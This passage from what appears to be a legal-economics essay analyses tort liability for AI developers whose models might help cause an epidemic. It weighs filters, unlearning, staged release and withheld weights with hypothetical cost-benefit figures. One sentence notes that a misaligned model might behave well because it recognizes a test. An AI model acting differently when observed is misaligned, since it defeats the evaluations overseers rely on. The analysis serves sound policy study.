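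The same *Risk Report* contains an example much closer to the epidemic case. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, the company revised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months. The revised rating was still no higher than "low". But an estimate of s made during those months would have been too high, and an outsider working from the published reports could not have known this.

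METR's findings about misalignment do not carry over directly to misuse. In one respect, a developer's estimate of misuse should be easier to check, because researchers can give a model to volunteers and observe what they achieve, whereas a misaligned model might behave well because it recognizes a test. A court could therefore give real weight to a developer's estimate of p₁ if the estimate rests on a controlled trial of the model the attacker used. The court should give much less weight to a rating alone, or to a blocking rate the developer calculated without checking that its filter was switched on.

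## Counting the benefits a safeguard would remove

Only the benefits that users would lose with a biology filter on count against the filter. In the earlier invented example, the model's benefits came to $10 billion a year, a hundred times the expected harm from epidemics, and users would keep nearly all of them with the filter on. A developer that left the filter off will still want to tell the jury about the full $10 billion.

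If the filter wrongly refuses one request in 2,000, and the refused requests are worth as much on average as the others, users lose $5 million a year. A jury that counted the whole $10 billion as lost would overstate the loss by a factor of 2,000. This mistake is easy to make because most published figures on the value of AI are totals, so a court has to work out the lost part itself.

### Pricing a refused request

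The yearly loss from a filter has several parts:

R × (v − a) + D + C + S.

R is the number of legitimate requests the filter refuses, v is the value an answer would have had to the user, and a is the value of whatever the user gets instead. D is the value lost to the delay the filter adds for everyone else, C is the cost of running the filter, and S is the loss to other people when research or defensive work stops.

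Suppose an answer would save a laboratory technician 15 minutes, worth $10 at $40 an hour. If a weaker model or a textbook would save 12 of those minutes, the refusal costs $2 instead of $10. A developer can reduce the loss in the same way by sending flagged requests to a weaker model. Counting refusals can also understate the loss, because people who learn that a model won't discuss viruses stop asking. The developer's records then show fewer refusals, although the loss is just as large.

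A delay of a tenth of a second on each of ten billion requests a year adds up to about 280,000 hours. At $20 an hour, that is $5.6 million, slightly more than the $5 million lost through refusals. But people probably can't use a spare tenth of a second, so a court could reasonably give the delay little weight.

The cost of running the filter counts once, whether the developer absorbs it or passes it on in a higher price. If the higher price drives some users away, what they lose by leaving also counts. The developer's lost sales mostly don't count, because when a customer moves to a rival, the revenue goes to another company and the public loses only the difference in value between the two products.

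The benefits a safeguard would remove are the hardest part of the balance to estimate. When a filter stops a security researcher from finding a flaw in software, the people who use that software lose some protection. A court can add this loss to the burden of the filter or subtract it from the harm the filter averts, but it should not do both.

### What people would accept to give up AI

The best estimates of what users gain come from surveys. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for money. Each of the 1,908 people in the final sample saw one randomly chosen offer, from $1 to $500. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers to estimate the share of users who would keep AI at each price. The median valuation is the price at which half would give it up, and the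 mean valuation is the area under the curve up to $500.

The median value per user was about $11 a month and the mean was $124.50. Multiplying the mean by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay. The companies' worldwide revenue from consumers was about $14.2 billion in 2025, so users seem to keep most of the value. *What is generative AI worth?* (Nguyen), the research team's tracking page, estimates the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The growth since March came from new users, as the average value per user fell slightly.

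The estimate comes from answers to a hypothetical question by people who take online surveys, so the true value could be higher or lower. The $500 limit lowers the estimate, and the one-month period may too, since losing AI for a year could harm someone more than losing it for twelve separate months. The survey also leaves out effects on other people, including faster scientific discovery and harms such as addiction.

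For a lawsuit, the bigger difficulty is that the question was about losing every AI tool. The average respondent used 2.6 of them, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Most people who lost one model would switch to another. The public would therefore lose far less than $172 billion if one company withdrew its model, and even less if that company only added a filter.

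Productivity statistics give a second kind of total. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) sees a small gain from AI but calls the signs of it "debatable and not large." That is his own reading of the evidence. The same November article separately reports a simulation, which found that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent. A developer should not present that 0.3 percent as a benefit to users, since it measures spending on construction and equipment, which a biology filter would hardly change.

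Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI's effect on the whole economy appears small so far, and that most firms use it lightly or not at all. They think the recent rise in productivity growth mostly has causes that predate generative AI. Brynjolfsson is more optimistic and thought the gains had started to arrive, as Ma (2026) reported in February in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*.

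*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026), a Chinese news report on whether AI has really raised productivity, includes Furman's rough estimate from July that AI might have added about half a percentage point to growth in total since 2019. Half a percent of American GDP is roughly $170 billion a year, close to the survey's figure. The two figures should not be added, because almost half of the survey's respondents use AI at work and probably counted some of the same gains.

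The dispute over productivity, though important to investors, matters little to the epidemic case. Even if AI's contribution were five times as large, the jury would still need to know how much of it depends on answers the filter would block.

### Losses that fall on a few people

The benefits are spread unevenly among users, with a median of $11 and a mean of $124.50. About 12 percent of users refused even $500. If each of them is counted at exactly $500, they account for $60 of the $124.50, or nearly half the measured value. The benefits may be just as uneven among firms. Furman told Feng that perhaps a tenth of companies have worked out how to get large gains from AI, while most have not used it on any scale.

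A biology filter's costs are more concentrated still. For the model worth $10 billion a year, valuing the refused requests at the average gave a loss of $5 million. If nearly all of those requests come from 5,000 biologists, and each loses $8,000 worth of working time, the loss is $40 million, eight times the first estimate. The average can also overstate the loss. If students sent most of the refused requests and could find the answers in a textbook within a minute, the true loss would be well under $5 million.

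A developer could find out which is closer by asking the people affected the survey's question. It could ask biologists how much money they would accept to give up the model's help with virology for a month, and ask security researchers the same about help finding software flaws. A sample of a few hundred would be more useful to a court than another national survey. Vetting those 5,000 biologists and exempting them from the filter would restore most of the value.

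Even a good survey of biologists would not measure what their work is worth to other people. Suppose the filter delayed by one month a vaccine that will save 1,200 lives a year. The delay would result in 100 deaths, a loss of $1.42 billion at the Transportation Department's value of $14.2 million per life, which is far more than everything else in the calculation. But most refused requests have no effect on any vaccine. If the chance of such a delay is 1 percent a year, the expected loss is $14.2 million a year. The developer has to multiply by that probability, just as the family has to multiply the deaths in an epidemic by the chance that one occurs, though each side will be tempted to treat its own rare event as certain.

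### Whose benefits count

Patients waiting for a vaccine and victims of an epidemic may never have used the model. Whether a court counts them could depend on the kind of claim. Bystanders can bring product liability claims, but Ramakrishnan argues that under much of the doctrine, courts still judge a product from the buyer's perspective. In negligence cases, courts consider everyone whom the risky conduct might foreseeably injure.

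His example is close to the epidemic case. A developer is about to publish a model's weights and can first fine-tune the model so that bad actors can't use it to cause a pandemic. This will unavoidably limit the model's use in legitimate biological research. The change is mostly a loss for the laboratories that plan to download the model, but mostly protection for nearly everybody else. Jurors who think mainly about what the product's users want could give the researchers' loss too much weight and the public's safety too little.

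Ramakrishnan adds that developers and their employees already tend to favor users, for profit and professional success. A legal test that also favored users would reinforce this tendency. He accepts that courts could adjust product liability to correct the problem, but expects this to be difficult.

A focus on consumers can also leave out benefits. If biologists use the model to develop a vaccine, most of the people the vaccine saves will be nonusers. A court that counted nonusers as possible victims but not as beneficiaries would favor the filter too much, and the opposite error would favor it too little. The better rule is to count both harms and benefits to everyone. California's jury instruction seems to allow this already, because it lists the "disadvantages" of an alternative design as a factor without limiting them to consumers.

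### Whether courts should balance at all

Some scholars would avoid most of this accounting by making developers strictly liable for the harm they cause. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares the idea to the rules for dynamite blasting and pet tigers. If rubble from a blast hits a neighbor, the blaster pays, and nobody needs to show which precaution was missing. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a model bill, separate from its product liability bill, that would apply strict liability to frontier developers that cause catastrophic harm.

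Strict liability still involves comparing costs and benefits, but the developer does it privately. A company that expects to pay for every epidemic its model causes will add a filter whenever the filter costs less than the damages it expects to avoid. The family would not have to name an alternative safeguard or prove that it was reasonable.

The law-and-economics scholar Steven Shavell argues that strict liability has a further advantage because it affects how much of a risky activity people do as well as how carefully they do it. Ramakrishnan illustrates the argument with a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles put pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury call the choice negligent. Under strict liability, the driver would have to pay for every accident and so would take the long route only if the view was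 worth the added danger. Weil applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that courts in negligence cases can examine a developer's precautions but not the decision to release a dangerous model in the first place. That seems too strong because, as Ramakrishnan replies, courts can find the release itself negligent, and a scenic drive is much more socially acceptable than releasing a model that may do serious harm.

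Strict liability can discourage a developer from providing benefits it isn't paid for. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a user who asks about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers a million such questions a year. The answers are worth $5 million to users and their families, the developer earns $100,000 from them, and a few people use the information to hurt themselves, at an expected cost of $1 million. The answers do $4 million more good than harm. But a strictly liable developer would expect to pay $1 million to earn $100,000, so it would train the model to refuse. Under a negligence rule that courts applied accurately, the developer would let the model answer, because answering is reasonable.

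Weil and Shavell would address this with subsidies. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes grants, tax credits and prizes for AI development that benefits outsiders, and notes that Congress already spends billions of dollars this way. He regards lenient liability as a poorly targeted subsidy because it rewards dangerous and harmless projects alike. He also expects strict liability to be easier for courts to apply, since they would not have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field. He thinks it would encourage companies to look for new safety measures, whereas negligence requires them only to adopt established ones.

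Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy doesn't change the decision about any particular answer. If the government gave the developer $50 million a year, the developer would keep the money whether or not its model answered questions about medicine, so it would still have the model refuse them. In this example, the developer would allow those answers only if it were paid more than 90 cents for each one. The government would need to set a suitable payment for every useful but slightly risky thing a general-purpose model can do. He doubts that any legislature will create such a scheme soon or that an agency could run it, and this is the most convincing part of his case.

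He concedes that negligence liability can suppress benefits too, because lawsuits are expensive and juries make mistakes. He proposes that judges dismiss weak claims early, sometimes by ruling that the developer had no duty. The fertilizer cases show the danger of early dismissal, since neither court weighed the additive's benefits against its drawbacks.

A narrower form of strict liability would cover only the most dangerous capabilities, but Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which ones qualify. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems abnormally dangerous, but it is hard to say the same of one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code. The Future of Life Institute's bill partly avoids this problem by basing liability on the size of the harm, so it would not cover most answers about medicine. In biology, however, a developer facing liability for an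 epidemic might still refuse to help virologists, because their work mainly benefits people who don't pay the developer.

*Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) takes a middle position in which different uses and harms fall under negligence, product liability, strict liability or a special statute. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2026) warns about treating any malfunction as grounds for liability. If a developer builds a filter to block harmful content, every harmful answer that gets through counts as a malfunction, however good the filter is, because the developer intended to block it. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures. A company could face more liability for a filter that misses one request in a thousand than for having no filter.

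### Should an activity that can't pay for its harms shrink?

Defenders of strict liability can accept that some useful answers would disappear. In *Powell v. Fall*, an English case from 1880 that Ramakrishnan quotes, the judge said that if the profits from a dangerous machine would not cover the damage it did, the machine "ought to be suppressed." Otherwise the people it injures bear the losses so that everyone else can benefit. *Just Strict Liability*, a law review article, similarly observes that a lenient negligence rule can act as a subsidy for activities that officials favor.

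This rejoinder is stronger when the benefits go to customers, because the developer can charge them. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) argues that AI developers and their customers capture most of the benefits while other people bear most of the risk. The survey results partly support him. Half of users value AI at more than $11 a month beyond what they now pay, so a developer could add $5 a month to cover its liability and most users would still value AI at more than they pay. Those who left would mainly be the people who valued it least.

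But the developer can't charge the patients who benefit from a customer's vaccine, or everyone whose software a security researcher makes safer. Strict liability is therefore likely to suppress too much work in biology and security research, where the risk of catastrophe is also greatest. The rejoinder is fairly persuasive for ordinary conversation and office work.

Vaccines are the usual test of this argument. They protect even people who never receive them, and those people pay the manufacturer nothing. Ramakrishnan thinks liability, including strict product liability, probably drove some vaccines off the market or reduced their supply. He cites the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that after Congress shielded manufacturers from liability, research flourished, several new vaccines won approval, and prices partly stabilized.

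That history is good evidence that liability can suppress a valuable product, but weaker evidence for choosing negligence over strict liability. Manufacturers faced both kinds of claim, and other factors affecting vaccine research changed over the same years. Congress also created a program in 1986 that compensates injured people without proof of fault. A tax on each dose funds the program, so the price of vaccines still covers much of the harm they cause.

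A similar shield is harder to justify for AI than for vaccines. A vaccine's side effects fall mainly on people who also receive its protection, and they are common enough for the government to estimate how much the tax must raise. An epidemic would mostly harm people who had no dealings with the developer, and there is no record to use in setting a tax. A vaccine maker often can't remove a rare side effect without losing the vaccine, whereas an AI developer can reduce its liability with a filter and keep selling nearly everything else the model does.

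## Weighing harm against benefit in a worked example

All the numbers in the following example are hypothetical, so the results illustrate the method and are not estimates for any real model. In a real dispute, the inputs would come from trials, forecasts, surveys and usage records, and would be much less certain.

A developer runs a general-purpose model on its own servers. Somebody could use it to start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. At $13 million per death, close to the US Department of Transportation's value for 2023, the loss is $1.3 trillion. The chance that the model leads to such an epidemic, beyond what attackers could do without it, is 0.1 percent a year. The expected loss is

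0.001 × $1.3 trillion = $1.3 billion a year.

### The filter

A filter would stop 80 percent of this harm and so avert $1.04 billion a year. Computing for the filter would cost $200 million a year. The filter would also wrongly refuse 500 million requests a year, costing users an average of 20 cents each time, or $100 million in total. The burden is therefore $300 million a year, which is $740 million less than the harm averted, so the filter passes the risk-utility test and the model without it is defective.

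The same comparison can be made without putting a dollar value on life. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people once in a thousand years kills an average of 100 people a year. The filter would save 80 of those lives each year, at a cost of $3.75 million per life.

The developer will probably say that 0.1 percent is far too high. The filter's break-even probability, at which its expected benefit equals its cost, shows how much that argument has to achieve:

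$300 million ÷ (0.8 × $1.3 trillion) ≈ 0.029 percent a year,

or about one in 3,500. Jurors who can't decide between 0.05 percent and 0.2 percent don't have to, because the filter passes at both.

The developer may do better to contest the value of the refused answers. If each wrong refusal cost the user $1.68 instead of 20 cents, the filter would only break even, and at $2 it would cost more than it saved. Cutting the computing bill from $200 million to $20 million would help the plaintiff by lowering the break-even probability to about 0.012 percent, but most of the remaining burden would come from the refusals, which cheaper computing would not reduce.

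### Adding unlearning

Suppose the developer could also make the model unlearn the most dangerous biology. This would halve the remaining risk and cost $400 million a year, nearly all of it in scientific work the model could no longer help with.

On an unprotected model, unlearning would avert $650 million of expected harm and pass the risk-utility test by $250 million. With the filter already running, only $260 million of expected harm remains. Unlearning would avert half of that, $130 million, and fail the test by $270 million.

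This result doesn't depend on how much the two safeguards overlap. Even if unlearning stopped every attacker who got past the filter, it would avert only the remaining $260 million, which is less than it costs. A plaintiff would do better to argue that the filter is weaker than the developer believes. If the filter stopped less than about 38 percent of the harm, enough risk would remain for unlearning to pass as well.

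The result also depends on the order in which safeguards are adopted. If the developer had already applied unlearning, the filter would avert 80 percent of the remaining $650 million, or $520 million, and would still pass. Under the rule that existing safeguards stay fixed in the comparison, a court could decline to require unlearning from one developer but require a filter from another that had already used unlearning.

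A plaintiff might try to avoid the problem by proposing both measures as one alternative. Together they avert $1.17 billion in harm and cost $700 million, so the package passes by $470 million compared with an unprotected model. But the filter alone passes by $740 million. Adding unlearning therefore reduces the net benefit by $270 million, which a court would miss if it looked only at the package's total. The developer should be allowed to respond to a package by showing that part of it would have been enough.

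### A three-month staged release

Now suppose the filter is running and the plaintiff says the developer should have given the model only to vetted users for its first three months. The remaining risk is $260 million a year, or $65 million over three months. Vetting would avert 90 percent of that, or $58.5 million. The developer will retire the model on the same date either way, so the delay shortens the public's exposure instead of postponing it.

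The model provides $10 billion a year in benefits, but its predecessor, which remains available, provides 90 percent of them. The delay therefore costs at most a quarter of the remaining $1 billion, or $250 million. Vetted users still receive $50 million of this during the delay, so the burden is $200 million. The staged release fails the risk-utility test because this burden exceeds the expected harm it would prevent by more than $140 million.

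The staged release could pass if the developer used the delay to improve the filter. Suppose vetted testers found a weakness during those months, and correcting it raised the share of harm the filter stopped from 80 to 90 percent for the next two years. That would avert another $130 million a year and bring the total to about $318 million. However, this total includes the whole improvement as a benefit of the delay. If the developer would have found the same weakness within six months of an ordinary release, the delay would account for only $65 million of the improvement, and the staged release would fail again.

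### Withheld weights

The next choice is whether to publish the weights or keep them on the developer's servers. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter, so publication would raise the yearly risk from 0.02 percent back to 0.1 percent. This probably understates the increase, because the developer would also lose the ability to ban users. Withholding the weights averts $1.04 billion in expected harm a year.

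The burden of withholding the weights is the value that open weights would give hospitals, researchers and others beyond what the hosted service provides, taken here to be $600 million a year. The developer would run the hosted service and the filter either way, so their costs cancel out. Withholding passes the test because the expected harm it prevents exceeds the burden by $440 million a year.

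In this example, withholding the weights is useful only because it keeps the filter working. Together, the filter and the closed weights still avert $1.04 billion in harm but cost $900 million, so they pass by a much narrower margin of $140 million.

### When a rival publishes an equivalent model

Suppose a rival now publishes the weights of an equally capable model, and 90 percent of would-be attackers could easily switch to it. The risk from the first developer's unfiltered model falls to 0.01 percent a year. Suppose also that 90 percent of the legitimate uses that a safeguard blocks can move to the rival's model. The filter's computing bill doesn't change.

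| Safeguard | Averts, no rival | Costs, no rival | Averts, with rival | Costs, with rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | $1,040 million | $300 million | $104 million | $210 million |
| Unlearning after the filter | $130 million | $400 million | $13 million | $40 million |
| Three-month staged release | $58.5 million | $200 million | $5.9 million | $20 million |
| Withheld weights | $1,040 million | $600 million | $104 million | $60 million |

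The filter now fails because most blocked attackers go elsewhere, while the developer still pays for the computing. Withholding the weights still passes, because the rival's model reduces the benefits and costs of withholding in the same proportion. That result would change if attackers found it easier to switch than hospitals did. If only 80 percent of the lost benefits of openness moved to the rival's model, withholding would cost $120 million and fail.

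The finding that withholding the weights passes the test is also fragile because it depends on treating the filter as fixed, and the filter is no longer worth running. Together, the filter and withheld weights would avert $104 million in harm and cost $270 million, so the developer could reasonably abandon both.

This result is uncomfortable because the public still faces nearly all of the original risk. If both developers published at about the same time, each could use the other's model to show that its own restraint would have achieved little. The calculation is correct for one company acting alone, but a regulator able to bind both could weigh the full $1.04 billion against their combined costs.

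### Changing the inputs tenfold

Without a rival, the verdicts depend only on the product of the probability and the death toll. Multiplying either one by ten has the same effect, and multiplying one by ten while dividing the other by ten changes nothing.

| Safeguard | Expected loss $130 million | Expected loss $1.3 billion | Expected loss $13 billion | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
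| Filter | Fails | Passes | Passes | 0.029% |
| Unlearning alone | Fails | Passes | Passes | 0.062% |
| Unlearning after the filter | Fails | Fails | Passes | 0.31% |
| Three-month staged release after the filter | Fails | Fails | Passes | 0.34% |
| Withheld weights | Fails | Passes | Passes | 0.058% |

Whether the developer should take each measure depends on which estimates in this range are used. At 10,000 deaths or a 0.01 percent probability, the developer need not take any of the measures, and at a million deaths or a 1 percent probability, it should take them all. Changing both inputs in the same direction makes the margins larger.

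The range is not extreme for this subject, since forecasters surveyed about epidemics differed by a factor of 200 or more. The example therefore gives little support to the claim that the balancing obviously favors strong safeguards, or to the claim that it obviously doesn't. The last column is more useful to a court than the verdicts because it shows which disagreements matter. An expert who puts the risk at 0.05 percent and one who puts it at 0.2 percent would disagree about withholding the weights and about unlearning alone, but agree about everything else in the table.

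Uncertainty about the probability can also change a verdict by itself. Suppose jurors think 0.01 percent and 1 percent are equally likely to be right. They should use the average, 0.505 percent, rather than 0.1 percent, which is ten times one figure and a tenth of the other. At 0.505 percent, unlearning passes even after the filter.

### Posner's break-even method

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and economist, applied similar reasoning to asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He called it inverse cost-benefit analysis. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) explains that Posner divided annual spending on preventing a catastrophe by the loss it would cause. The result is the probability of catastrophe that the spending implies. If the best estimate of the real probability is much higher, society should spend more.

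Posner valued a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion and put spending on prevention at $2 billion a year. Dividing the spending by the loss gives an implied annual probability of one in 500,000. Posner thought the actual probability was much higher but gave no number, and Parson guessed it was between one in 100 and one in 10,000. For an asteroid two kilometers across, the implied probability was about one in 800 million, while the estimated chance of a strike was about one in 250,000.

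The method is attractive for a jury because jurors only have to decide whether the probability is above or below a threshold, not estimate it exactly. But the time periods have to match. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, gives the example of a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century. Annual spending on protection has to be compared with an average of 2,500 deaths a year, not 250,000. A plaintiff who compared the filter's annual cost with the full $1.3 trillion would make its benefits look more than 4,000 times its cost.

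It can also be hard to decide which spending to count. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* objected that Posner had included only direct spending on biodefense. The article guessed that adding intelligence, military operations and general biotechnology would raise the implied probability to between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, which makes it much harder to argue that the country was spending too little. An AI developer could raise the same objection. The filter's $300 million implies a probability of 0.023 percent. If the developer also spent $1 billion a year on other safety work, it could claim an implied probability of 0.1 percent, exactly the stipulated risk, and say it was already doing enough.

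Parson's main criticism is that the method compares totals, while a good decision depends on what the next dollar achieves. If spending E reduces the probability P according to P = k ÷ Eᵃ, where k is a constant, then the best level of spending satisfies

E ÷ L = a × P.

Posner's ratio equals the probability only when doubling the spending halves the risk (a = 1). If no available measure reduces a risk, the right amount to spend on it is nothing, however terrible it is. If a cheap measure eliminates the risk, the right amount may be far below the expected loss.

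A court can use Posner's method safely if it divides each safeguard's cost by the part of the loss that the safeguard would prevent, as in the table's break-even figures. Once the filter is running, unlearning removes only a tenth of the original risk, so its break-even probability is 0.31 percent, which is above 0.1 percent. Dividing its $400 million cost by the full $1.3 trillion loss gives 0.031 percent, which wrongly makes unlearning look worthwhile.

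Posner also proposed cutting the value of a life a hundredfold for risks of death below one in a million. If a court applied that cut to each person's own risk, the result of the example would reverse. Averaged over the world's population, the epidemic gives each person about a one in 80 million chance of dying in a given year. Each death would then count for $130,000, so the filter would avert only $10.4 million in harm and fail the test by a wide margin. Parson finds Posner's reasons unpersuasive, partly because standard economic models give a constant value of life for all small risks. The proposal would be especially bad for product safety, since a company could make a danger count for almost nothing by spreading it over enough people.

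### Weitzman on fat tails and Nordhaus's reply

The example assumes that the epidemic kills exactly 100,000 people, but a real one could kill many more. Pandemic deaths have a fat-tailed distribution, which means that extreme outcomes are rare but still common enough to matter a great deal. The worst pandemics account for most of the deaths. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) explains fat tails by contrasting stock prices with human height, which never reaches nine feet. American stocks once rose 50 percent in a month, while under a normal distribution with the same average and spread, the largest monthly rise expected in 150 years would be about 16 percent.

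Suppose the epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, and the chance that it kills more than D people is 100,000 ÷ D. Making D ten times larger then makes the chance a tenth as large. The average death toll depends on the maximum toll included in the calculation. In the table, any epidemic deadlier than this maximum is counted as if it killed only the maximum number.

| Largest epidemic counted | Average deaths | Filter averts per year | Unlearning after the filter averts per year |
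|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 100,000 | $1.04 billion | $130 million |
| 1 million | 330,000 | $3.4 billion | $429 million |
| 100 million | 790,000 | $8.2 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 8 billion, roughly everyone | 1.2 million | $12.8 billion | $1.6 billion |

Each tenfold increase in the size of the largest epidemic counted adds 230,000 deaths to the average, and there is no natural cutoff below the world's population. Unlearning passes once the calculation includes epidemics of up to about 800,000 deaths. With a thinner tail, where an epidemic at least ten times as deadly is a hundredth as likely, the average would never exceed 200,000 deaths, however large the epidemics counted, so unlearning would fail.

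The economist Martin Weitzman argued that people usually can't tell which kind of tail they face. Past experience contains too few extreme events to establish how quickly events become rarer as they get more extreme, and this uncertainty makes the tail fatter. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he combined 22 studies of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, which implied roughly a 5 percent chance of more than 7°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 10°C. He described his own extension of these figures as extremely crude, but thought that leaving out such outcomes could make an analysis badly misleading.

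In his dismal theorem, Weitzman showed that under certain assumptions the expected loss is infinite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down. He got a finite answer by limiting how much society would give up to avoid the end of civilization, much as the value of a statistical life limits what people will pay for their own safety. The answer then depends heavily on the limit chosen.

His fellow economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem requires unusual conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simplified version. Let c be the consumption people have left after a disaster, and let the probability density near zero shrink in proportion to cᵏ. A larger k means that near-total losses are rarer. Let α measure how sharply people's need for each extra dollar rises as they become poorer. When α is above 1, the expected loss is finite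 if

k > α − 2.

It is finite when α is 2.5 and k is 1.5, and infinite when α is 3.5 and k is 1. A fat tail alone is therefore not enough to make it infinite. Nordhaus adds that the infinite case leads to absurd choices. For example, society would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of a collision.

His most useful point for the filter is that the theorem doesn't model any policy. Even if a disaster's worst outcomes dominate the expected loss, they don't affect the choice between two policies if neither policy would prevent or lessen them. A group capable of designing a pathogen that kills hundreds of millions of people could probably also get past a filter or restore knowledge that a developer had tried to remove. Suppose the safeguards work as stipulated against epidemics of up to a million deaths but stop none of the larger ones. The filter then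 averts about $2.4 billion a year and unlearning about $300 million. Unlearning again fails the risk-utility test, however fat the tail is beyond a million deaths.

A court should consider unlikely but very large death tolls as well as the most likely one, as Weitzman rightly argues, but Nordhaus is right that it should count those deaths only to the extent that the safeguard would prevent them. An expert witness who reports the average toll should therefore also estimate how well the safeguard works against the most capable attackers, who may cause most of the expected deaths.

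Very small probabilities create a separate problem, which Phillips-Robins calls fanaticism. At $13 million per death, human extinction would be a loss of about $104 quadrillion. A $300 million safeguard would pass if it reduced the yearly chance of extinction by about one in 350 million. No trial or survey could distinguish that reduction from one of one in 35 billion, at which the safeguard would clearly fail.

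Phillips-Robins suggests that people should be more doubtful of an estimate when it claims an enormous benefit. He would still start with cost-benefit analysis, but would also require a plausible argument in words whenever the result depends on tiny probabilities of huge losses. A plaintiff can make such an argument for the biology filter by describing the steps of an attack and showing which answers the filter would block. A similar argument would be much harder to make for a one in 350 million chance of extinction.

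### Sunstein's limited precaution

A different approach, the strong form of the precautionary principle, calls for regulating a potentially harmful activity even if nobody can show that serious harm is likely. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the principle "leads in no direction at all," because every choice, including inaction, creates some risk.

Unlearning illustrates the objection. With the filter already in place, it would lower the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic from 0.02 percent to 0.01 percent, but it would also deprive vaccine researchers of the model's help. If this raised the yearly chance of failing to stop an equally deadly natural epidemic by 0.01 percentage points, unlearning would save no lives on balance and still cost $400 million. A rule against taking chances with epidemics would prohibit both using unlearning and leaving it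 out.

Sunstein defends a narrower kind of precaution in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. It applies under Knightian uncertainty, when people can name the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. A regulator might then use the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein thinks this makes most sense when one option's worst outcome is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and the precaution doesn't require very large sacrifices.

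When experts can at least agree on a range, he would try break-even analysis first. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator can adopt it without knowing the odds within that range.

Suppose experts in the epidemic case reject the 0.1 percent figure and will say only that the probability is between 0.005 and 1 percent. The filter would then avert between $52 million and $10.4 billion a year in expected harm. Its $300 million cost falls inside this range, so break-even analysis doesn't settle whether the filter is worthwhile. Sunstein's conditions seem to favor the filter, because the possible harm is catastrophic and the cost is 3 percent of the model's $10 billion in annual benefits.

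A strict maximin rule would instead reject the filter. The filter stops only 80 percent of the harm, so the worst outcome with it is the same epidemic plus a $300 million cost. Phillips-Robins points out that maximin gives no guidance when no policy can rule out the worst case, which is true of almost every AI safeguard. To recommend the filter, a regulator has to care about making the worst case less likely, and so has to consider probabilities.

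*Phillips-Robins* also rejects the idea that decision-makers can do without probabilities. A developer that leaves the filter off is in effect assuming that the risk is below 0.029 percent, whether or not it says so. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, and that the dogs can still face real uncertainty. That is a fair reply about what people know, but a jury has to reach a verdict anyway, and *Phillips-Robins* is more persuasive about what the jury should do.

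In this case the two approaches largely agree. Jurors who gave the 1 percent figure only a 3 percent chance of being right, and otherwise accepted 0.005 percent, would reach an average of about 0.035 percent, which is above the filter's break-even probability. When a safeguard is cheap compared with the possible loss, an ordinary expected-value calculation often leads to the caution that supporters of the precautionary principle want.

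The results of maximin and cost-benefit analysis diverge more as precautions accumulate. Lawfare published an argument that AI is a prime example of a technology suited to maximin regulation. But Sunstein warns that a society that paid to remove every danger of unknown probability could have nothing left for dangers it knows are likely. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that averting several catastrophes may not be worth the total cost, even when averting each one alone would be. The filter, unlearning, staged release and withheld weights would together cost $1.5 billion in the first year, more than the expected loss of $1.3 billion, although each might look affordable to a regulator considering it alone.

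| Approach | Filter | Unlearning after the filter | Staged release after the filter | Withheld weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, 100,000 deaths | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Posner's ratio, using each safeguard's full cost | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fat tail up to the world's population | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fat tail, but no protection above a million deaths | Yes | No | No | Yes |
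| Limited precaution, probability unknown | Yes | Doubtful, because it hinders vaccine research | Only if the delay costs users little | Arguable, depending on whether $600 million is tolerable |

All of these approaches support the filter, so a court could require it without deciding which theory of catastrophic risk is correct. The choice of theory does matter for unlearning and the staged release. Expected value is the best rule for them, provided it includes the unlikely, extreme outcomes that the safeguard can affect, because it counts deaths from a delayed vaccine the same as deaths from an attack. A plaintiff who wants unlearning in addition to a filter would need evidence about epidemics several times deadlier than the one assumed here, and about whether unlearning would stop the people capable of causing them.

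## How the weighing goes wrong in court and inside companies

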